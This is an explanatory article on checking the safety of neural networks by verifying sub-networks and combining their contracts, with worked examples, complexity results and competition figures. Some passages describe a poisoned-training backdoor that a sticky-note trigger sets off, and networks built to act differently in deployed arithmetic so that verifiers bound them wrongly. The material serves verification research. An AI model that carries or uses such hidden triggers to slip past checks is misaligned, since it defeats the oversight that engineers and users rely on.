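# Checking the safety of small sub-networks instead of a whole neural network

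## What it means to check part of a network

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. It turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the name of a traffic sign, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, which are the network's *parameters*. Anyone who wants to use a network to control a car or an aircraft needs reason to think that it will not do something dangerous, which is hard to establish for a large network. One suggestion is to divide the network into smaller parts, check each part, and infer that the whole network is safe.

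In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a survey of how AI systems fail or come under attack, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security suggested that developers might give each core function of a system to a small model, then check and verify that model. ("Connectionist" AI covers neural networks and related methods.) This would require proof and explanation methods that work at least on moderately small models. Methods for proving that a network behaves correctly existed in 2020, but they had produced few practically usable results. Whole networks are hard to check because training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and nobody can tell from the parameters what the network will do with the rest. Even LeNet-5, a 1998 network that reads handwritten digits, has about 60,000 parameters and 2^6272 possible inputs.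 VGG-16, which recognises objects in photographs, has about 135 million parameters.

Under the proposal, developers should minimise the size of a safety-critical system "subject to the desired performance", but a smaller system may not perform well enough. Berghoff and colleagues found that simple, readable models such as decision trees mostly do better than neural networks on tables of data, as in finance or health care, but cannot compete with them in computer vision and speech recognition. The proposal is also brief and tentative. It relies on one cited example, a visual-reasoning network that Mascharka and colleagues published in 2018, and does not explain how verified modules would combine into a verified system.

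### Parts and interfaces

Berghoff and colleagues had in mind a system that engineers compose from small networks at the outset. Other researchers start with one large trained network and cut it up afterwards. The same vocabulary serves for both, and it begins with the fact that a network is a chain of functions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, write a network of L layers as

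f(x) = g_L( … g_2( g_1(x) ) … ),

where each layer g takes a list of numbers and returns another list, not necessarily of the same length. In a common kind of layer, each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, which then passes through a *ReLU*, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

A *sub-network* is any part of a network that can be run as a function with its own inputs and outputs. The easiest kind to obtain is a *layer block*, which consists of consecutive layers. Almost any network has layer blocks, because the only requirement is that it has layers. A *functional module* is a sub-network that does an identifiable job and depends little on the rest of the network. A network may contain several functional modules or none. The *interface* between two parts is the set of values through which one influences the other.

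For example, a five-layer network might turn a camera image into a steering angle and have ten units in its third layer. Cutting the network after that layer gives two blocks. The first turns an image into ten numbers, and the second turns those numbers into an angle. The ten numbers are the interface between the blocks. If four of the ten units track how sharply the road bends and the other six track nearby vehicles, then the four road units and the units that feed them in layers 1 and 2 form a functional module, provided the vehicle units have little effect on them. That effect is rarely zero. If a few connections run from vehicle units in layer 2 to road units in layer 3, the values on those connections are also part of the module's interface, and an argument that omits them does not apply to this network.

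Layer blocks have a milder form of the same problem. Many networks contain shortcut connections that skip layers, and a shortcut from layer 1 to layer 5 would let information bypass the ten numbers. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on proving properties block by block, therefore divides networks so that the inputs of each part form a complete cut through the network's computation graph, and no information can bypass them.

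### What a safety property is

To check a part, or a whole, one needs a statement to check. A *property* is a precise statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) has the usual notation:

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out.

According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the property that researchers study most is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a given input if its output stays the same, or nearly so, under all small changes to that input. For a classifier and an image x₀ of class c, the input set contains every image within some small distance ε of x₀, and the output set contains only c. Even letting each pixel of a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit shift by one grey level out of 256 gives an input set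 of at least 2^784 images, or about 10^236.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to check properties closer to what a driver would mean by safety. They examined a network from the carmaker Audi that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should head next. One of their properties is roughly that whenever the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left. The output set is easy to state as a few inequalities on the suggested direction, but the input set is difficult because nobody can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to recognise such bends from the values in a late layer, and used its output to state the property. Anything they prove doesn't cover bends that this small network misses.

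Robustness has the opposite weakness. Its sets are easy to write down, but they cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen images, so a network can be robust around a thousand photographs and still fail on the next one. In either case, "safe" means only that the checked property holds.

### Testing, proof and inspection

One can assess a network by running it on samples, by proving a property of it, or by looking inside to work out how it operates. Berghoff and colleagues describe an attack that shows how these approaches differ. An attacker adds doctored photographs to the training data, showing stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them, and labels them as signs for a speed limit of 100. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit of 100.

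Tests on ordinary photographs will not reveal this, because none of them shows the note. A single failed test refutes a property for good, but a run of passed tests supports only a statistical conclusion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) derives that conclusion from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. In its usual one-sided form, if a fraction p of n independent random tests fail, then with confidence 1 − α the true failure probability is at most

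p + √( ln(1/α) / 2n ).

With 10,000 tests, no failures and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 1.5 per cent. The inequality is known to be very cautious, as the paper concedes; an exact calculation for the case of no failures gives about 0.05 per cent. Both figures hold only for inputs that arrive in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Berghoff and colleagues note that inputs crafted to fool a network rarely turn up by chance, but that attackers can search for them efficiently. Testers can search for them too. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls testing and directed searches for failures crucial for critical systems, but acknowledges that they give no formal guarantee.

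A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, including untested ones. It does this by showing that no counterexample exists, meaning no input in the set whose output breaks the rule. If it finds a counterexample instead, developers can study that failure. Quite often it does neither, because it runs out of time or memory or its estimates are too rough. To save effort, many verifiers compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every value that can occur and possibly some that cannot. If the over-approximation of the outputs lies inside the permitted set, the property is proved. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those values. The work also grows steeply with the size of the network, which is why it would help to check smaller parts.

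A proof of local robustness around a clean photograph of a stop sign would not cover the sticky note, because the note changes a patch of pixels by a large amount and the proof covers only small changes. To check for stickers, someone would have to think of them first and write a property about them.

Inspection might not need that foresight. A person who found units in the network that respond to yellow squares and push the answer towards "speed limit" would learn of the trick without seeing a doctored sign. This is the attraction of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. But it yields a hypothesis about how the network works, which can be incomplete or wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient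 for the crucial failures that tests of behaviour handle badly.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows one way such a hypothesis can fail. Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a selection of a network's components that they believe drives some behaviour. They run the circuit as a function by holding everything outside it at fixed values, so a circuit is a sub-network and a candidate for a functional module. They usually test it by checking that its outputs agree with the network's on a sample of inputs. In experiments on standard vision models, Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the inputs could break this agreement for circuits tested only on samples. To address this, they feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, treat the pair as one larger network, and use a verifier to prove that the two outputs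 stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a region. This proof shows that the circuit can stand in for the network in that region, but showing that either behaves safely there requires a separate proof.

### Contracts between parts

Even after checking every part, we still need to connect the results. The standard tool is the *contract*, which pairs an assumption about a part's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs when that assumption holds. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* proves a property of the whole by proving a contract for each part and showing that the contracts fit together.

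*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) explains the idea with an emergency braking system that must stop the car within three seconds if the traffic light is red. One part of the system is a neural network that classifies the colour of the light from a camera image. The other part is the braking controller and the vehicle. The contract for this second part assumes that the reported colour is red and guarantees that the car's speed will be zero within three seconds. It doesn't involve images, and engineers can prove it with ordinary methods. They must then *discharge the assumption*, which means showing that the rest of the system satisfies it. In this example, they must show that the network reports red whenever the light is red.

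Nobody knows how to prove this for every image of a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose to prove it for regions around clusters of similar training images. The proof then guarantees only that the car stops for red lights whose images fall in a proven region. For other images they want a *runtime monitor*, which raises an alarm during operation if an assumption used in the safety argument is broken, so that the car can take some fail-safe action. They also allow engineers to test a component instead when proof is impractical, but the guarantee for the whole system is then empirical.

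Inside a single network, the interface values seldom have a meaning as handy as "red", so a contract usually states numerical ranges for them. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* contains a small example. A network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and the property is that its first output always exceeds its second. When the network is cut in the middle, two values pass from the first part to the second. A quick over-approximation shows that they stay within ±5 and ±10, but these ranges are too loose to prove the property in the second part. Ranges of ±3 and ±5 would be more useful, but the verifier may be unable to prove that the first part's outputs stay within them. With ±4 and ±7, the verifier can prove both that the first part's outputs stay within the ranges and that the property holds for any values within them.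 Together, these results prove the property for the whole network. The ranges must therefore be wide enough to prove for the first part and narrow enough to prove the property in the second, and simple ranges that do both may not exist.

The method is older than its use on neural networks. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified each program in a network by a pair of assertions, and used those pairs to prove the whole network correct. Their programs ran side by side and communicated only through messages. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, addressed the harder case of parallel programs that can change each other's stored data. Jones added to each program's specification a "rely-condition", which records what the programmer may assume about interference from outside, and a "guarantee-condition", which limits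 the interference the program itself may cause. A chain of layer blocks fits a simpler rule for steps that run one after the other, which Jones credits to earlier work. If the first step leads from condition P to condition Q, and the second from Q to R, then the two in order lead from P to R.

*A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1985) points out that when two parts of a system rely on each other, every contract can be true even though neither assumption holds and so neither guarantee applies. A proof has to break this circular dependence somewhere. A network that runs once from input to output has no such dependence, but a car does, because its steering determines what its camera sees next.

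Jones wanted programmers to settle these conditions before they built anything, so that they would never depend on "some final test whose failure might expose an erroneous assumption". Nobody trains a large neural network that way, so the interface conditions have to be derived from the finished network. Any claim that a network is safe because its parts are safe therefore raises three questions. How much work does dividing the network save, after counting the work of finding the contracts? Which properties of the parts carry over to the whole? What does the argument assume at the interfaces, and has anyone proved that those assumptions hold?

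## Theory: why a smaller network costs less to check

A ReLU network is hard to verify because each unit can behave in two ways, passing on the weighted sum it receives or outputting zero. Both behaviours are linear, so if the sign of every sum were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But the signs depend on the input, and the property being checked has to hold for a whole set of inputs.

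Verifiers therefore begin by bounding the values each sum can take over the input set. If the bounds show that a unit's sum is always positive or always negative, the unit needs no further analysis. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, the unit is *undecided*, and the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one for each sign. It then recomputes the bounds within each case, and the added condition often decides other units.

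Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property is that y never exceeds 1, which is true because y is the absolute value of x. Simple bounds can't prove it. They show only that each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, which allows a total of 2, and they leave both units undecided. Splitting on the sign of x proves the property. If x is positive, the unit that receives −x outputs zero, so y = x. If x is negative, the other unit outputs zero, so y = −x. y can't exceed 1 in either case. A single split decides both units, so the verifier examines two cases instead of four.

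### What the worst case predicts

With n undecided units, there can be up to 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so the theoretical maximum is 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The verifier needed far fewer. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often decided the rest. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing in total. The verifier ran out of time on the other four.

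Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that deciding whether some input breaks the property is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

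1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 when none is. A network that adds up one such expression per clause can output the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that checked every network quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof had a gap. Network inputs can be fractions, so Katz and colleagues added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units let other values through, and replaced them with

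ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. With this and another repair the result holds. (Katz and colleagues had also corrected the flaw in a later version.) Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so cutting a network into very shallow blocks does not by itself make the blocks easy. Having few ReLUs does help. If the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, the checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

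NP-completeness means that no method will be fast on every network, assuming that 3-SAT has no fast method. It doesn't determine how long a particular trained network will take to check. Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with about two minutes allowed for each. Some of those tasks originally took days or never finished. The competition also includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

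Size only partly determines how hard a network is to verify. Another set of competition problems comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify. Better algorithms make verification easier. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, 2025) reports a way of tightening bounds that removed 96 per cent of the cases in some instances. This is a 25-fold reduction, though having five fewer undecided units would shrink a full case split by about as much.

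### Forty undecided units

Suppose that the bounds leave 40 units undecided and that splitting on one unit never decides another. The verifier must check 2^40 cases, about 1.1 trillion. If the network divides into two blocks with 20 undecided units each, the total is 2^20 + 2^20, or about 2.1 million. At a thousand cases a second, the whole network would take 35 years and the two blocks 35 minutes. The blocks take less time because the verifier no longer has to combine every case in one block with every case in the other, so the two counts are added instead of multiplied.

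This calculation assumes that a suitable interface statement is already available, meaning a set of values that provably contains every output of the first block and for which the second block provably satisfies the property. It also assumes that the second block still has only 20 undecided units when its inputs range over that set. If the set is too large, the bounds inside the second block widen and more units become undecided. With 30 undecided units, that block alone would have about 1.1 billion cases.

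The saving is also smaller when the whole network is easier to check than in the worst case. If 12 splits are enough to settle all 40 units, the whole network has at most 4,096 cases. Two blocks that need six splits each would have at most 128 cases in total. That is 32 times fewer, compared with about half a million times fewer in the worst case.

### Memory

Verifiers run out of memory as well as time. The fastest ones run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have less memory than the main computer. Many of them bound each unit's value from above and below with two linear formulas in the values of an earlier layer. If both layers have 10,000 units, one formula per unit takes 100 million coefficients. At four bytes per coefficient, the upper and lower bounds together take up 0.8 gigabytes, so a verifier that handled 30 cases at once would fill a 24-gigabyte GPU. Tools can store these formulas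 more compactly when the layers have a regular structure, but memory use still rises quickly with layer size.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* tests this limit directly. It ran two leading verifiers on image classifiers made of repeated groups of three layers, using a 24-gigabyte GPU. Both handled networks of up to nine groups and ran out of memory on anything larger. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, corresponds to 16 groups. A verifier that runs out of memory stops without an answer, so giving it more time doesn't help. Checking one block at a time takes less memory because the GPU needs to hold the bounds for only that block.

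### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition gave most tools a 24-gigabyte GPU and capped most sets of problems at about six hours. These are some of the results of the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks (randomly generated) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
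| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The tasks also differ, since some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, whereas the organisers of the last three sets in the table had removed tasks that a simple method could already prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but it gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition. A false proof would seldom be detected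 in the transformer set because few of its tasks have known counterexamples.

Three pairs of image classifiers in the same report give better evidence that size matters. Each pair has one design at two widths, trained with a method meant to make robustness easier to prove. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The wider network raised the number of timeouts from 658 to 1,433 in one pair and from 236 to 401 in another. In the third, the number barely changed, from 134 to 132. So a smaller network of the same design is often easier to check, but not always. All these networks are tiny compared with modern language models, which have billions of parameters.

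### Counting tests

A small module can also be faster to test, although the number of inputs matters more for testing than the number of ReLUs. Trying ten values of each input in every combination takes 10^d tests for d inputs. A module with three inputs therefore needs 1,000 tests, while one with eleven needs 100 billion, which would take more than three years at a thousand tests a second. Stray connections can add this much testing time, because if a module has three intended inputs and eight minor ones from elsewhere in the network, a thorough test has to vary all eleven.

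The competition results fit this pattern. One entrant, SobolBox, treats each network as a black box. It samples inputs, then searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds without having proved it. On the lattice networks, which have two inputs, it gave the right answer in all 32 tasks, even though the largest network has 67 million parameters. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it solved 157 of 186 tasks. On networks with 400 to 800 inputs that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, it found all 17 violations but settled only one of the 45 properties that hold.

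Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work for the collision-avoidance system simulated 1.5 million encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the points tested. An even grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs would have only about 17 values per input. Proving safety from a grid also requires a limit on how much the output can change between neighboring points.

Covering the input space takes fewer tests for a small module than for a large network, but estimating the failure rate by random testing takes just as many. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality depends on the number of tests, not the number of inputs, so ten thousand tests without a failure support the same statistical conclusion for a three-input module as for a network that takes whole photographs as input.

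### When the saving disappears

A block from the middle of a network can have more inputs than the whole network. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers, with an average of 50 ReLUs per layer. Cutting the network after the third hidden layer leaves a second block with half the ReLUs but about 50 inputs. Testing every combination of ten values per input would take 100,000 tests for the whole network and about 10^50 for the block. The block may be easier for a verifier that splits on ReLUs, but it is much harder for one that divides up the input ranges, as some verifiers do with small networks.

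Joining parts can even make checking easier. One set of competition problems involves a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers attached it to an image-generating network, so that the combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. The controller alone would have one input for every pixel. Nine tools gave the right answer on all 60 tasks. However, the proof for the combined network covers only images that the generator can produce.

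The second block must also be safe for every value the interface statement permits, including values that never occur, so the proof can fail even when the network is safe. If we cut the small network from earlier just before the final addition, the interface consists of a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Each ranges from 0 to 1, and no narrower ranges are correct. These ranges allow a = b = 1, which would give y = 2, so the second block fails its check, even though a and b are never both positive. Using the statement "a + b is at most 1" would make the proof succeed, but that is the original property, and proving it takes the same case split as before.

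An exact description of which interface values occur would exclude impossible values. For a first block with 20 undecided units, that description may need up to 2^20 pieces, one for each case. If the verifier then has to check 20 undecided units in the second block for every piece, the total can again reach 2^40 cases. A useful interface statement has to summarise those pieces in a form the verifier can check quickly, while keeping the facts on which the property depends. Such a summary may not exist, and the case counts for the two blocks do not include the work of looking for one.

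*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* searches for ranges by trial and error. It estimates each interface value's range by searching for extreme values, widens the estimate somewhat, and runs a verifier to try to prove it. If the proof fails, it uses the wider range that the verifier could prove. In the paper's small example, the sampled values stay within ±2 and ±4, well inside the ranges finally proved. Each round reruns the verifier on every block, and a block with 1,000 outputs has 2,000 limits that might need tightening, so the method tries to tighten only a chosen number of the widest ranges. On one test network, the search ran out of time on 15 of 20 problems.

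The method also chooses where to cut the network to reduce this work. It gives priority to places where few values cross, because each value needs its own range, and to places late in the network, where its designers expect the ranges to be less imprecise. It also makes each block as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are fewer blocks and fewer interface statements to find.

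## Theory: what carries over from the parts to the whole

Contracts for the parts of a network are useful only if together they imply something about the whole network. For two parts that run one after the other, the rule for combining their contracts is short. Let A be a set of inputs, I a set of interface values and G the set of permitted outputs.

If part 1 maps every value in A into I, and part 2 maps every value in I into G, then the whole network maps every value in A into G.

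This holds because part 1 turns every input in A into a value in I, and part 2 turns every value in I into a value in G. The output for every input in A therefore lies in G. A longer chain needs one more interface set for each additional part.

Jones credits this rule to earlier work on consecutive program steps; here it is written with sets instead of conditions. It requires only that each part be a function, so it applies to layer blocks, functional modules and ordinary code, and a person does not have to be able to interpret the set I. If the property is true of the whole network, both proofs are possible in principle when I is the exact set of values that part 1 produces from A. The difficulty is describing that set, or a slightly larger one, in a form that a verifier can use.

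### What separate ranges leave out

The absolute-value network from the last section shows how the description can fail. Part 1 maps x in [−1, 1] to the pair h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and part 2 adds them, so y = |x| is at most 1. The pairs that occur form an L, with arms running from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and to (0, 1). Separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ describe the whole unit square, including the impossible pair (1, 1) that made the earlier proof fail.

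Adding the statement "h₁ + h₂ is at most 1" cuts the square down to a triangle that still contains the L, and part 2 satisfies the property everywhere in that triangle. Splitting on the sign of x proves the new statement for part 1, but linear bounds prove it without a split. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + ½. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the sum lies between 0 and 1.

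*Affine arithmetic* computes bounds while keeping track of which quantities depend on the same input, so that related terms can cancel. Rules for plain ranges treat two appearances of one quantity as unrelated, so they miss these cancellations, which are common in the layers of a network. *Spelunking the Deep* (2022), a paper on three-dimensional shapes represented by neural networks, uses affine arithmetic because plain ranges proved far too wide.

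The triangle is too loose for some properties. If part 2 computed the smaller of h₁ and h₂ instead of their sum, its true output would always be 0. But the triangle contains the point (½, ½), so the best upper bound provable from it would be ½. An interface statement has to keep the facts on which the property depends.

*Interval analysis*, a fast and common verification method, in effect cuts a network at every operation and passes only separate ranges across each cut. By the sequential rule, these ranges always contain the true values. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for a simple set of three labelled points on a line, no ReLU network of any shape lets interval analysis prove all the robustness that is possible there, even though networks with that robustness exist. They also proved that when nine or more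 points sit two units apart with alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove the correct label within half a unit of every point for any network with one hidden layer. These theorems do not apply to methods that analyse each block precisely or pass relations such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 from one block to the next.

### Conditions at the interface

The proof of the sequential rule treats the parts as mathematical functions. For a network in use, the conclusion holds only under these conditions:

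- Everything that earlier parts do to later ones passes through the interface.
- Each guarantee lies inside the next part's assumption.
- The interface values mean what the property supposes.
- The weights and the arithmetic are those that the verifier checked.

A shortcut connection is the simplest way for influence to bypass the interface. If a shortcut added x/2 directly to the output of the absolute-value network, the output would be |x| + x/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = 1. Both contracts would still be true, but they would not account for the shortcut. Shared statistics can also bypass the interface. Many networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales values by their average and spread. If the network computes these statistics from the group of images it is processing, the result for one image depends on the others, and the statistics are part of the interface. Fixing them after training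 removes the problem. Two parts that read and write a common memory also influence each other, so a contract that omits the memory does not cover either part.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write this condition into the logic. They consider a controller network N inside conventional software S inside a physical world W, and split the proof of a safety property Φ into two statements:

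ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

Here ψ is the network's contract. The second statement covers every function that satisfies ψ, so its proof cannot depend on anything else about the network. If engineers retrain the network, they only need to prove ψ again. But the formula assumes that the software uses the network only as a function of the listed inputs.

Contracts can all be true and still fail to connect. Suppose a further part takes one value h and outputs

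z = 10 · ReLU(h − 1).

This part's contract assumes that h lies in [0, 1] and guarantees that z is 0. When h = |x| and x is in [−1, 1], the part always outputs 0. But if x is 1.3, h is 1.3 and z is 3. Every contract is still true, because the earlier parts' contract does not cover x = 1.3 and this part's does not cover h = 1.3. The excess of 0.3 has become an error ten times as large, and a steeper function would enlarge it further. A guarantee that is only too loose has a milder effect. If the earlier parts could guarantee only that h is at most 2, the best provable bound on z would be 10, though the true value is 0. Some tools search for suitable ranges automatically, and a runtime monitor can watch for values outside them.

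A value can also be in the right range but have the wrong meaning. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) calls the difficulty of linking values to their meanings the *embedding gap*. Its example is a car whose sensor measures its distance from the centre of the road. The safety property is in metres, but the software rescales readings from [−4, 4] to [0, 1] before the network receives them, so 2 metres becomes 0.75. If another programmer rescaled from [−5, 5] instead, 2 metres would become 0.7, which is 1.6 metres on the network's scale. A range check would miss this error because every value would still lie between 0 and 1.

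Developers commonly write such a property three times, for the training software, the verifier and the program that checks the proof about the rest of the system, and someone has to judge informally whether the three versions agree. In the Vehicle language, they write the property once, in metres, along with the rescaling, and a compiler produces the version for each tool. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes verifying transformations between representations as well as contracts and interfaces. These methods suit interfaces that engineers design, but values in the middle of a trained network usually have no formula defining what they represent. A property about bends in the road therefore needs a separate argument that the relevant values track bends.

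The last condition concerns the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and to 1 if it subtracts first, and parallel hardware may change the order from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment, for instance by swapping the two classes. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly.

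A small gap between each guarantee and the next assumption will usually allow for ordinary rounding, but not for a deliberately built switch of this kind. Changed weights are easier to catch. The system that Daggitt and colleagues describe in 2026 stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model file, when the verifier succeeds. It checks the file against the hash when someone uses the proof, but the hash does not cover the hardware's arithmetic.

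### Sensitivity multiplies

One can also bound how fast the outputs change, rather than where they lie. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. For example, if a positive output means "brake", the current output is 0.5 and L is 10, then no input change smaller than 0.05 can stop the braking. A bound on L is therefore one way to prove local robustness.

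Bounds on how much each part magnifies changes in its input always carry over to the whole. If part 1 feeds into part 2, and they magnify changes by at most L₁ and L₂, the whole magnifies them by at most L₁ × L₂. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) lists this rule and two others. The bound is L₁ + L₂ when a network adds the outputs of two parts, and √(L₁² + L₂²) when it places the outputs side by side.

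In the absolute-value network, part 1 has a constant of 1. While x keeps its sign, only one of h₁ and h₂ changes, and by the same amount as x. If x crosses zero, the pair moves from one arm of the L to the other, and the straight-line distance between the two points is less than the change in x. Part 2 has a constant of √2, because raising both h₁ and h₂ by d moves the pair by √2 × d and the sum by 2d. The product is √2, or about 1.41, but the constant of |x| is only 1, because part 2 magnifies most when h₁ and h₂ rise together, and part 1 never makes them do so. As *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out, multiplying the best constants for two parts need not give the best constant for the whole.

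In practice the estimates are often looser. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes what is arguably the most popular estimate for large networks. It multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer's weights and uses almost no information about the ReLUs. Here it gives √2 × √2 = 2. These errors compound with depth. If each of ten blocks overstated its share by a factor of √2, the resulting bound would be 32 times too large, which is still valid but probably useless. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a method that multiplies the weights of successive layers together before measuring their stretch. This is provably never worse than the simple product, but it no longer treats each layer separately.

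### Failure rates add

Many parts come with a measured failure rate instead of a proof. Say that a part fails when it breaks its guarantee although its assumption held. If a chain of parts gives a forbidden output, some part in it must have failed first, so the probability of a forbidden output is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. Twenty parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time give a bound of 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one part fails is

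1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2 per cent.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves both versions for predictions made up of several components, and notes that the sum holds however strongly the errors depend on one another.

If twenty parts each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are dependent, the overall failure rate can be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all the parts fail on the same inputs, to 20 per cent, if no two ever fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studies chains of steps that share inputs and a language model, so they tend to fail together. The sum of the parts' failure rates is then too pessimistic, but using a lower figure requires evidence about the dependence. To guarantee 1 per cent overall from the sum alone, each of the twenty parts would have to fail at most 0.05 per cent of the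 time. *PASC* (2026), a method for chains of language-processing steps, avoids dividing the permitted failure rate among the steps. It scores every step on each test example, keeps the worst score and sets a limit on it. This gives a guarantee for the whole chain, but requires running the whole chain.

Dividing the system weakens the statistical evidence. If the assembled system passes ten thousand tests, its failure rate is at most about 0.05 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, as calculated earlier. Testing twenty parts ten thousand times each takes 200,000 runs, and even if every part passes, the upper bound on their combined failure rate is about 0.9 per cent. Confidence in that bound falls to about 80 per cent, because each part has a 1 per cent chance of a misleadingly good result and those chances add up.

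The sum is also correct only if testers measured each part's error rate on the inputs it receives in the assembled system. Suppose part 2 errs on 1 per cent of clear images and half of blurred ones. On a test set with 2 per cent blurred images, its error rate is about 2 per cent. If 60 per cent of the images that part 1 passes on are blurred, the rate is about 30 per cent, even though part 2 has not changed. An average depends on how often each input occurs, so accuracy measured on one distribution of inputs does not carry over to another. If no event's probability differs by more than d between the two distributions, the error rate can rise by at most d. In this example d is 58 percentage points, so the guarantee is of little use. A proof for every value in I does not have this weakness, because it holds however often each value occurs.

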